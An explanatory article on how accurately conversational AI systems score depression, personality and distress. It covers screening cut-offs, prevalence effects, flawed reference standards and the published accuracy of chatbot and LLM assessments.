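# When AI Misjudges Mental Health and Sensitive Traits

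## What is a conversational AI assessment, and when is it wrong?

A conversational AI assessment uses an AI system to give a person a score or label based on what they say or write in a dialogue. The score may represent how depressed or anxious the person is, a personality trait, or a stigma-related trait, which can mean either a characteristic that others may hold against the person or the person's own prejudice towards such a characteristic. Psychologists usually get these scores from questionnaires with fixed answers, and clinicians reach their judgements by interview. A conversational assessment combines the two methods by letting people answer in their own words and converting their answers into a number.

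Chatbots were used to assess mental health before ChatGPT existed. Until 2023, research on mental health chatbots was dominated by rule-based programs, which follow a fixed decision tree and present the items of a standard questionnaire one by one. Researchers have since moved towards large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can interpret answers that no programmer foresaw. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models accounted for 16% of mental health chatbot studies in 2022 and 45% in 2024. Chatbots are attractive because they can assess large numbers of people. About 970 million people had a mental disorder in 2019, and more than half of people with symptoms get no timely evaluation, partly because there are too few professionals.

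### Screening, diagnosis and triage

Whether a score is wrong depends partly on what it is used for. Screening is a quick check to find people who may have a condition and need fuller assessment. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, describe two steps: giving a questionnaire with a preset cut-off to people not already identified as possibly depressed, then examining everyone who reaches the cut-off. A chatbot that only gives a score has completed only the first step. Health authorities disagree about whether even the full procedure is worthwhile for depression. When Negeri and colleagues wrote, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended it, but its Canadian and British counterparts did not.

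A diagnosis is a judgement that a person has a condition. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) says that major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms on more than half the days of the past two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The clinician must then rule out a physical cause, normal bereavement and a past manic episode. A person chatting about their mood may mention none of these, so a system can interpret every sentence correctly and still have no basis for a diagnosis.

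Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs help, and from whom. A total score can badly mislead that decision. Kroenke and colleagues introduced the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire whose last item asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Someone who answers "nearly every day" to that item and "not at all" to the rest scores 3 out of 27, far below the usual cut-off, but may need help the same day.

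### Three settings

Some chatbots are built only for screening. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, based one on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a seven-item depression questionnaire. The chatbot works through ten prompts in a fixed order. For the item on self-criticism, it asks whether people criticise themselves more than before, blame themselves for their shortcomings, and worry that bad events are their fault. It replies politely without commenting, then matches the combined answers to one of four graded statements, from no self-blame (0 points) to self-blame for anything bad that happens (3 points). Jin and colleagues treat a high score as a reason for clinical assessment. They excluded people with severe depression from their trial because nobody had yet shown the tool to be safe for them.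 *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* describes a similar chatbot that administers the PHQ-9 and clarifies questions as it goes. In that study, 132 adults in the United Kingdom and China tried it.

In other projects, the model scores text from an interview conducted by a human or a diary the person kept, and never talks to the person. Among the studies that Morales Gil and colleagues collected, one had GPT-4 estimate social anxiety from 51 semi-structured interviews, and another had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 look for depression in two weeks of app diaries from 91 people. The model is limited to what the text contains, so if the interviewer forgot to ask about sleep, the model can't recover that information.

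In the least controlled and most familiar setting, a person opens a general chatbot, describes a bad month and asks what is wrong. No questions or cut-off are set in advance, and the person chooses what to tell, often with a suspected diagnosis already in mind. The chatbot usually replies with a paragraph rather than a number. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* that researchers increasingly test general-purpose models on assessment, diagnosis and risk evaluation. But a test that supplies a complete case description doesn't show how a model handles the incomplete accounts that make this setting hard. One study in Morales Gil and colleagues' review comes closer to this setting by comparing doctors' and chatbots' replies to 239 questions from online consultations about autism.

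### How ConvScale turns talk into a score

ConvScale, a prototype from the National University of Singapore, shows how a conversational assessment gets from the first question to the final score. In *ConvScale*, Qin, Meng and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep the structure of a questionnaire while letting people talk. They chose the General Self-Efficacy Scale, ten statements about a person's confidence in coping with difficulties. Self-efficacy is not a mental disorder, but the scale is suited to a first test because it is well established and measures a single thing.

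The assessment uses separately prompted components. For example, the fourth statement on the scale is about dealing efficiently with unexpected events. A planner receives this statement and the recent conversation. It checks whether the person has addressed the core of the statement, whether the answer is vague or off-topic, and whether another question would add anything useful. It then chooses to follow up, move to the next statement or end the interview, and passes an instruction to an interviewer. The interviewer turns the instruction into one open question in a natural tone. The person sees only this question, not the statement.

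After the interview, a scorer gathers the answers relevant to each questionnaire statement and extracts the passages that bear directly on the belief or ability in question, which Qin and colleagues call evidence statements. It then rates the questionnaire statement on its original response scale, using only these passages, and writes a short reason for the rating. If the evidence looks too thin, the scorer searches the whole transcript for related passages before choosing a rating. The person's overall score is the average of the ten ratings.

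An error can enter at any of these points. The planner may accept a thin answer and move on, or the interviewer's friendly rewording may no longer match the statement. The scorer may treat one good story about a crisis at work as proof of general confidence. The written reason helps a reader check the rating, but a fluent reason can accompany a poor rating as easily as a good one. The search for more evidence always ends in a score, because the design doesn't include abstention, which would let the system decline to rate when it has too little evidence.

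In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) used a different design. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, held 20 short conversations with each person about topics such as travel wishes and recent mistakes. A separate scoring model then read all 20 transcripts together and estimated five personality traits. Scoring the transcripts together allows the model to weigh one answer against another, but a reader can no longer trace a point on the scale to a particular remark.

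### Equal averages, different people

Researchers decide whether a score is wrong by comparing it with a reference standard, such as a clinician's interview or a validated questionnaire. A score more severe than the reference supports is an overestimation, and a less severe one is an underestimation. For ConvScale, the reference was the questionnaire itself. Qin and colleagues had 18 people complete both the questionnaire and the ConvScale interview, and half of them took the questionnaire first.

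The average scores did not differ significantly, either on any single item or overall. This is weak evidence of agreement, because with 18 people a test can easily miss a real difference. More importantly, comparing averages cannot detect errors that cancel out. Suppose a questionnaire gives Anna 6 points and Ben 14, while an AI interview gives Anna 14 and Ben 6. The average is 10 both times, but if a clinic offers help from 10 points up, using the AI interview would leave Ben without help he needs and flag Anna unnecessarily.

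In ConvScale's results, the AI's scores and the participants' own scores had similar averages, but about four in ten pairs of item scores did not match. Eighteen people and ten items make 180 pairs. Qin and colleagues asked the participants to reconsider the items on which the two scores disagreed, and counted 72 adjustment decisions (the participants sided with the AI in 38 and with their own answer in 31). The published test statistics imply almost the same number of disagreements, 73, and different overall scores for 15 of the 18 people. On the first item, about solving difficult problems, only four people's scores differed, all in the same direction. With four differing pairs, the test that Qin and colleagues used cannot reach the usual threshold for significance, however lopsided the differences are.

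Matšenas and colleagues rely on the same kind of result when they call the scores for three of their five traits "statistically equivalent" in a sample of 33. They acknowledge that the sample may have been too small for one of the three, conscientiousness. To demonstrate equivalence, researchers must state beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out a difference of that size.

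A correlation is more informative about individuals than a comparison of averages. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. ConvScale's overall scores correlated at 0.58 with the questionnaire's, and squaring that figure shows that the two share about a third of their variation. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample is small. By the standard approximation, the true correlation could lie anywhere between roughly 0.15 and 0.82. Even a perfect correlation would not prove the scores right, since a system that added five points to everyone's reference score would correlate perfectly with the reference and push many people over a cut-off.

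Qin and colleagues also examined internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a scale hang together. If ten statements all reflect one underlying trait, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items,

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha approaches 1 when items rise and fall together, because the total then varies far more than the items do separately, and it falls to about 0 when they vary independently. Alpha was 0.85 for the questionnaire and 0.60 for ConvScale, with a wide uncertainty range for ConvScale (0.22 to 0.82). These values correspond to an average correlation between two items of around 0.36 on the questionnaire and around 0.13 in the ConvScale interview scores. In a further analysis, nine of the ten questionnaire items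 reflected a single common factor, compared with only four of the ten ConvScale items.

Qin and colleagues suggest two causes. People talk at length about some topics and barely touch others, so the evidence is uneven. The scorer also rates each statement from a different part of the conversation, while people filling in a questionnaire answer from one overall picture of themselves. This partly inflates the questionnaire's alpha, because someone who ticks ten similar statements in a row may answer them the same way out of habit. A higher alpha doesn't mean the scores are more accurate, since a scale can be consistently wrong, but alpha does indicate how much of an individual's score is noise. By the usual formula, the typical error in one person's score is about 0.39 standard deviations at an alpha of 0.85 and about 0.63 at 0.60.

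### From a score to a flag

Most uses of a score require a yes-or-no answer, so someone has to choose a cut-off, the score at or above which a person counts as having a likely problem. The PHQ-9 is the standard example, and many AI systems imitate it or use it as their reference. People rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total between 0 and 27. Kroenke and colleagues divided that range into five bands with boundaries at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because those numbers are easy to remember. They then compared the scores of 580 primary care patients with the judgments of mental health professionals who interviewed the same patients without knowing their scores.

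| PHQ-9 score | Severity band | Patients with major depression | Patients with another depressive disorder | Patients with no depressive disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Minimal | 1 | 8 | 348 |
| 5–9 | Mild | 4 | 23 | 93 |
| 10–14 | Moderate | 8 | 17 | 23 |
| 15–19 | Moderately severe | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| 20–27 | Severe | 14 | 3 | 2 |

This table yields three measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the assessment flags. With a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 flagged 36 of the 41 patients with major depression, or 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the assessment does not flag, here 472 of 539, or 88%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, 36 (35%) had major depression, so about two in three flags for major depression were wrong in the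 study that established this respected questionnaire.

Half of the 67 patients who were wrongly flagged had some other depressive disorder, so a conversation with a doctor would still have been worthwhile for them. Whether a flag counts as a false alarm depends on which condition the assessment is meant to find.

Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but misses more cases. Negeri and colleagues pooled data from 100 studies and 44,503 people. In the studies that used interviews designed for clinicians, a PHQ-9 cut-off of 5 had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 53%. At 10, both were 85%. At 15, sensitivity fell to 52% and specificity rose to 96%. Researchers often report the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer it, because the right choice depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary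 examination.

### Why the same tool errs more often in some places

Someone who has just received a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. Sensitivity and specificity alone cannot answer that. The answer also depends on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

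Suppose an assessment with 88% sensitivity and 93% specificity is given to 1,000 people in a clinic, 20% of whom have depression, and to 1,000 members of the public, 5% of whom do.

| Per 1,000 people | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 200 | 50 |
| Found | 176 | 44 |
| Missed | 24 | 6 |
| Do not have the condition | 800 | 950 |
| Falsely flagged | 56 | about 67 |
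| Share of flags that are right | 76% | 40% |

The assessment is the same in both columns, but the general group has fewer people with the condition and more healthy people to flag by mistake, so most flags in that group are false. An unflagged result is also more reliable there. Fewer than 1% of unflagged people in the general group have the condition, compared with about 3% in the clinic.

The 93% specificity in this example is somewhat generous. In Kroenke and colleagues' data, it is the share of patients with no depressive disorder of any kind who scored below 10. If patients with milder depressive disorders are also counted among those who should not be flagged, specificity drops to the 88% used in the previous calculation. At 5% prevalence, false flags then rise to 114, and only 28% of all flags are correct. In Negeri and colleagues' pooled figures, the positive predictive value of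 the PHQ-9 at a cut-off of 10 is similarly low at 5% prevalence, at 23%, and rises to 65% at 25% prevalence.

This matters for chatbots because developers tend to test them where patients are easy to find. Jin and colleagues recruited through a centre that offers psychological consultations, and 24% of their participants had a diagnosis of depression. Among users of a phone app for the general public, that share would be much smaller. Even if the chatbot's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a larger share of its flags would be false than in the trial.

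### When the reference is wrong

All of these calculations treat the reference standard as the truth, but it is never perfectly accurate. Self-report depends on people understanding the questions as the designers meant them and being willing to answer frankly. When researchers in Rakai, Uganda, asked people living with HIV to explain PHQ-9 items in their own words, four of the nine items caused trouble. *Cognitive interviewing to assess and adapt three measures of mental health symptoms* describes one participant who thought the item about "little interest or pleasure in doing things" was about difficulties in doing work, and answered "not at all". Some participants also found it hard to distinguish "not at all" from "several days" in Luganda. If an AI interviewer correctly identified such a person's symptoms, its result would differ from the questionnaire's, and a study that used the questionnaire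 as its reference would count the difference as the AI's mistake. Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge this problem for personality, where nobody can observe the true trait directly, and call validation "inherently circular".

Clinicians are an obvious alternative, but they disagree too. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes a comparison from fifty years ago in which American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. Stricter written criteria followed, but Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025) conclude from a review of 93 studies, *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, that the problem remains.

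The best-known modern test of agreement between clinicians accompanied DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, each in their usual way. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For major depressive disorder kappa was 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports as "questionable". If each of two clinicians diagnosed 20% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that the second confirmed only about 42% of the first one's diagnoses. The trial leaders, writing in Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, attribute the low figure to fluctuating symptoms and to other conditions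 that often accompany depression. They add that earlier trials had screened patients carefully and trained the clinicians specially, whereas theirs imitated ordinary practice. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect changes in patients between the two interviews, but this is still the level of agreement to expect when a study uses one ordinary clinical diagnosis as its reference.

Researchers can reduce the noise by giving interviewers a script, but the results then depend on which script they choose. *Probability of major depression classification based on the SCID, CIDI, and MINI* (2020) combined data on 69,405 people from 212 studies. Among people with similar symptom scores, the odds of being classified as having major depression were 46% higher with the MINI, a brief interview that staff without clinical training can give, than with the SCID, a longer one designed for clinicians.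 Negeri and colleagues found that, at the same cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 questionnaire had a sensitivity of 85% against interviews designed for clinicians, 74% against the MINI and 64% against other fully scripted interviews. The scripted interviews probably label some people depressed who are not, and when those people correctly score low on the PHQ-9, it appears to have missed them. A chatbot's published sensitivity could shift by a similar amount if its developers tested the same software against a different interview.

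## How accurate are the scores?

Published accuracy for conversational assessments ranges from near-perfect to barely useful, largely because researchers set up the tests differently. Reading a tidy case description is easier than drawing symptoms out of a person who rambles, forgets or holds back, and researchers have mostly tested the easier task. Leung and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and found 29 studies in which a general-purpose model screened for or diagnosed a mental health condition. Thirteen used invented cases, 14 used existing records or transcripts, and only two collected new data from people. In one of those two, a GPT-based screening conversation agreed closely with clinical diagnosis, but the sample was very small. In the other, a model rated the mood of short written answers. The ratings helped predict whether a person's depression would soon worsen,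 which is closer to monitoring than to diagnosis.

### Pooled results

Eight of the 29 studies gave enough detail for Leung and colleagues to pool sensitivity and specificity. The ranges below are 95% prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of a similar new study would fall.

| Model | Estimates pooled | Sensitivity | Range for a new study | Specificity | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
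| GPT-4 | 4 | 83% | 2–100% | 77% | 10–99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 70% | 0–100% | 96% | 95–96% |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 61% | 10–96% | 94% | 87–96% |

A clinic that adopted GPT-4 because of the 83% could find that it detected nearly every case or almost none. The intervals are so wide because the pooled results come from very different tests. Some concerned depression or anxiety, others post-traumatic stress or suicide risk. The texts ranged from diaries to emergency notes, and researchers checked the models' answers sometimes against a questionnaire and sometimes against a psychiatrist's judgment. The rows also draw on partly different studies, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4 raises more false alarms than its predecessors.

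Morales Gil and colleagues give a more favorable summary of 18 studies, with sensitivities of 84% to 93% and specificities of 80% to 96% for depression and anxiety. They also include a much worse result for post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers used GPT-3.5 to detect the disorder in accounts by 1,295 women who had recently given birth, with a symptom questionnaire as the reference. It found 20% of the cases, and 24% when the prompt included examples. A classifier that the researchers trained on numerical representations of the same accounts found 85%, although its specificity was only 75%. The accounts evidently contained signs of the disorder that GPT-3.5 missed when prompted.

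### Written cases and simulated patients

Models score best on vignettes, short written case descriptions that researchers use to test clinicians or models. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on obsessive-compulsive disorder in which GPT-4 was right 96.1% of the time, clinical psychologists 81.5% and primary care physicians 49.5%. In the vignette studies that Leung and colleagues reviewed, models also did well on depression and social phobia, but less well on schizophrenia and on conditions whose diagnosis depends on timing, such as acute stress disorder. A high vignette score shows that a model can apply the diagnostic criteria, but gives little evidence of whether it would have asked the right questions.

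In tests with simulated patients, the model has to ask questions to get the information it needs. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) turned psychiatric records into characters played by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026. Each character has a list of facts, with a rule for whether to volunteer each fact, mention it when the topic comes up, reveal it only in reply to a direct question, or hold it back at first. PsyCIDRA, the system being tested, interviews the character for up to 16 exchanges. A separate component then reads the transcript and names up to three possible diagnoses, or none. The study compares this result with the psychiatrist's diagnosis in the original record.

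On the 53 cases that Mohammadi and colleagues used while developing PsyCIDRA, the system's first diagnosis was exactly right 83.0% of the time. On 81 new cases it was exactly right 60.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the same model with a plain prompt. Some of the drop is probably due to a wider mix of disorders in the new cases, but a fall of 22.5 points is still a reason to distrust results from cases that developers have already seen. Most published studies don't have a separate set of new cases.

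Psychology experts also interviewed 30 of these simulated patients under the same 16-exchange limit, and their first diagnosis matched the record in 29 cases. These cases were different, so the result is only roughly comparable with the 60.5%, but it suggests that a skilled interviewer could usually find the necessary information. The test may favour the AI, because GPT-5.6 Terra played both patient and interviewer, and a model may interpret its own phrasing better than someone else's.

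Clinicians also outperformed models in *MentalHospital* (2026), another simulated environment, which compared 12 models with eight experts and 14 trainees. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. Yet the best models received higher subjective ratings than the experts for diagnostic rigour, so a convincing explanation can evidently be rated highly even when the answer is wrong. Models did better when they only had to rate symptoms from a transcript. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked above 64% of 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews.

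### Recorded interviews

Real interviews contain detours and half-answers that vignettes lack. *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* (Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 100 transcripts from DAIC-WOZ, a public collection of American research interviews. The models had to predict each interviewee's answers to the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on self-harm. GPT-4o did best, but it picked the exact answer, from 0 to 3, only 48.9% of the time. With the answers reduced to yes or no, its accuracy rose to 75.9%.

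Even 75.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answers "no" will usually be right when few people have a symptom. Teferra and colleagues therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for predictions no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. GPT-4o's yes-or-no predictions averaged 0.25. On the item about unusually slow or restless movement, five of the seven models scored zero or below. A person reading a transcript has trouble with that item too, because the transcript doesn't show how someone moved.

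Total scores tend to look better than single items because some of the item errors cancel out. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o read interviews with ten standardised patients, people who play a scripted role, and scored them on the Hamilton scale, a depression scale that clinicians complete. Its totals had a reliability of 0.97, close to the experts' 0.99, but it reached perfect agreement on only two of the 21 items, compared with 11 for the experts. *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) predicted totals on the 24-point PHQ-8 from DAIC-WOZ interviews, with an average error of 2.91 points. An error of three points can move someone from 8 to 11, past the usual cut-off of 10.

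### The same 275 people

Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, reviewed ten studies of depression screening from speech or text, most of which used language models older and smaller than those behind today's chatbots. The studies had 3,001 participants, but about four in five came from two sources: older Mandarin speakers at Chinese clinics, and university students who wrote in English to a Romanian chatbot. The reviewers counted six studies that used the same 275 DAIC-WOZ interviewees or a subset of them, though their table lists five.

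Good results from several teams strengthen a finding much less when the teams share participants. A system can learn quirks of those interviews, such as a recurring question, that have nothing to do with depression. The best result in the review came from a DAIC-WOZ study that combined text and voice. It reported an area under the curve of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen depressed person would score above a randomly chosen non-depressed one 99 times in 100. Nobody had tested that system on outside data, and other models in the review that used speech clearly lost accuracy when researchers tested them that way.

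Arias de la Torre and colleagues conclude that language-based models perform about as well as the PHQ-9. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because nine of the ten studies used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 as a reference. Comparing a system with a questionnaire can't show how many cases of depression both missed. The reviewers acknowledge the problem and call for studies that use clinical diagnoses instead.

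### Hospital records

Hospital records provide a clinician's diagnosis and far larger samples. Sun and colleagues took the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six psychiatric centres in China and, in January 2025, asked GPT-4.0, GPT-3.5 and GLM-4-Plus, a Chinese model, for the most likely diagnosis. They compared each answer with the diagnosis at discharge. GPT-4.0 was exactly right for 71.7% of patients, close for 16.3% (for example, "mood disorder" for a manic episode) and wrong for 12.0%. It did worst with adolescents, at 61%, and best with patients aged 60 or over, at 79%. GPT-3.5 was exactly right for 68.8% of patients overall.

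This is the best evidence on real clinical text, but a chatbot's users can't expect the same accuracy. A psychiatrist had already interviewed each patient and written up the findings in professional language. Sun and colleagues removed the admission diagnosis from the notes but left in drug names such as lithium and clozapine, which can reveal the diagnosis. They also dropped 2,896 of the original 12,819 records for incomplete notes or an unclear diagnosis, and these probably included many of the hardest cases. No doctors read the same notes for comparison. Since every patient had a psychiatric disorder, the study can't show how often the models would diagnose one in a healthy person.

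Only eight patients had a developmental disorder such as autism. GPT-4.0 identified all eight, but just 31% of the patients it put in that category belonged there, which means it gave about 18 other patients the label wrongly.

### Live conversations

The chatbot that Jin and colleagues built on GPT-4o and a short form of the Beck Depression Inventory is one of the few that have been tested live against a clinical diagnosis. A psychiatrist had diagnosed depression in 28 of the 115 participants. With a cut-off of 3 out of 21, the chatbot flagged 25 of the 28 (a sensitivity of 89.3%) and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 87 (a specificity of 88.5%). The participants also completed the PHQ-9, which had a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 86.2% at a cut-off of 5, the best for this sample.

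Jin and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 because it worked best on these same people, and a cut-off chosen this way tends to perform worse on a new group. At 4, the questionnaire's established cut-off, the chatbot would have found 22 of the 28 and wrongly flagged only two people. Because the sample is also small, finding 25 out of 28 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 73% to 96%, by a standard calculation.

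The choice of participants made the task even easier. Jin and colleagues excluded anyone whose main diagnosis was another mental disorder, so the chatbot never had to distinguish depression from an anxiety disorder, for example. Participants had seen the psychiatrist within the previous 48 hours and may have known the conclusion. The comparison with the PHQ-9 is also odd, because the median score of the people with depression was only 6, well under the usual cut-off of 10. If their depression was mild, the chatbot did well to detect it, but if the questionnaire worked unusually badly in this group, outperforming it is weak evidence of accuracy. Of the participants the chatbot flagged, 71% had depression, but at a prevalence of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 29% of flags correct.

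In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PHQ-9 score changes when a chatbot, HopeBot, gives the questionnaire. In March and April 2025, 132 participants filled in the PHQ-9 themselves and then, in the same session, went through it with HopeBot. GPT-4o interpreted each reply as one of the four standard answers, and ordinary software added up the points, so the model could not make arithmetic mistakes. The two totals were identical for 59 people (44.7%). The average difference was close to zero, and about 95% of the differences were no more than roughly four points in either direction. Even so, 37 people (28.0%) moved to another severity category.

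The 28.0% rate of category changes is about what the width of the categories would produce, given an average gap of 1.26 points, ignoring direction. Most PHQ-9 categories are five points wide. If scores are spread evenly within a category, a one-point change moves one person in five over a boundary, and a 1.26-point change moves about one in four. The shifts are therefore mostly small differences that happened to fall near a boundary. They can still matter to the person, because the boundary between "mild" and "moderate", a score of 10, is also the usual cut-off for a flag. Thirty-nine people scored 10 or above on the questionnaire and 37 did with HopeBot, but those totals don't show how many people crossed the cut-off in each direction.

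A changed score could be an error by GPT-4o, a better answer after clarification, or the ordinary variation between two attempts at the same questions. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone did the questionnaire first, and nobody did it twice without the chatbot to show how much scores vary on their own. Clarification probably played some part, since 44 people asked HopeBot to explain an item or its scoring and 41 of them found the explanation helpful. If it were the main cause, the changes should cluster among those 44. If GPT-4o had misread replies, an independent rater who scored the same transcripts would disagree with it. A clinician's interview would still be needed to show which score was more accurate, because participants' greater confidence in the chatbot's version doesn't establish that.

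The agreement may also be higher than it would be in practice. Participants could remember the answers they had given shortly before. Guo and colleagues also excluded 15 of the 191 people who enrolled because their answers to the study's open-ended survey questions were too thin, such as single words. People who write like that are probably the hardest to assess through conversation.

Other live tests cover more conditions but use weaker reference standards. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* describes an AI interviewer called TalkToAlba that forms a hypothesis and then tries to validate it. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the study covered nine disorders in 303 people but relied on participants' own reports of earlier diagnoses. If someone had since recovered and the AI correctly found no disorder, that result would count as a miss.

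Mohammadi and colleagues also tested PsyCIDRA, a purpose-built system, on 101 adult volunteers in Iran, again using GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model. Two psychologists read each transcript without seeing the AI's conclusions and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA agreed with their decision for 79.6% of its 49 participants, and the plainly prompted model for 65.4% of its 52, but in groups this small the gap could be due to chance. Both versions also analysed all 101 transcripts. The psychologists declined to name a disorder in 58 transcripts, but the plainly prompted model named one in 31 of them, and PsyCIDRA in 19, about a third.

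The psychologists could judge only the information the AI interviewer had drawn out. If the AI never asked about past mania, both would miss it and still count as agreeing. That risk is real here because the psychologists rated PsyCIDRA's diagnostic questioning slightly lower than the plainly prompted model's (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5), although they preferred PsyCIDRA's rapport and conversational flow.

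### Distress detection in the background

Companies that run general chatbots look for signs of crisis in ordinary conversations, even when no one has asked for an assessment. They often use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

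OpenAI gives no sensitivity or specificity for this detection. It reports that GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, but that figure measures the quality of the replies, not how many users in danger the system recognises. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

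Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, better than almost any result above, monitored a million users, of whom 0.15% were at risk.

| Per million users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk (1,500) | 1,350 | 150 |
| Not at risk (998,500) | 9,985 | 988,515 |

Only about 12% of the 11,335 flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.86%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. A company also can't estimate prevalence simply by counting flags, because this detector would flag 1.1% of users, more than seven times the share truly at risk. OpenAI warns that its own estimates may change materially.

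Missed cases push companies to lower the threshold for a flag. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the company's safeguards had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. Suppose such a change raised the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 95% but lowered its specificity from 99% to 98%. Among a million users, it would find 75 more people at risk and wrongly flag almost 10,000 more. That may be acceptable if a flag only brings up a helpline number, but not if it sends the police to someone's home.

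## Do the errors run too high or too low?

Two equally accurate systems can fail people in opposite ways, one by finding illness in healthy people and the other by missing people who need help. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which way models err. Kim and colleagues recorded interviews between psychiatrists and 101 adults receiving cancer care in South Korea. During each interview, the psychiatrist rated 39 items from 0 to 3, with a 2 or 3 counting as clinically significant. Most items were psychiatric symptoms, and the rest covered physical symptoms and disruption to the patient's life. Between June and August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same items from the Korean transcripts. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Kim and colleagues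 warn that later versions may err differently.

The models agreed closely with the psychiatrists, with intraclass correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A second psychiatrist who re-rated 30 of the cases reached 0.91. When a model and a psychiatrist disagreed about whether an item was significant, the model had usually scored it higher. Overestimates made up 142 of GPT-4o's 248 errors (57%), 211 of Claude's 301 (70%) and 225 of Gemini's 355 (63%). Across all 3,931 ratings, the psychiatrists marked 743 items as significant, while GPT-4o marked 779, Gemini 838 and Claude 864. The excess per patient was statistically significant for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-4o. The models overestimated even though they were instructed to give the lower score when the evidence was unclear.

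These counts exaggerate the tendency, however, because most symptoms in the sample were absent or mild. The psychiatrists rated 3,188 items below the threshold, so the models had over four times as many chances to overestimate as to underestimate. Error rates within each group look quite different:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-significant items rated as significant | 4.5% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
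| Significant items rated as non-significant | 14.3% | 12.1% | 17.5% |

All three models were roughly two to three times as likely to miss a given significant symptom as to overrate a given minor one. They made more overestimates in total only because minor symptoms were so common.

### Where the errors came from

A psychiatrist then reviewed every error without knowing which model had made it. In 29% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, the transcript was too ambiguous to show who was right. The psychiatrist sorted the remaining errors by cause. The table gives the number of ratings that were too high, then the number that were too low.

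| Cause | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity criteria misapplied | 35 / 41 | 76 / 13 | 81 / 13 |
| Indirect hints misread | 9 / 23 | 25 / 44 | 17 / 71 |
| Bodily symptoms of illness read as distress | 7 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
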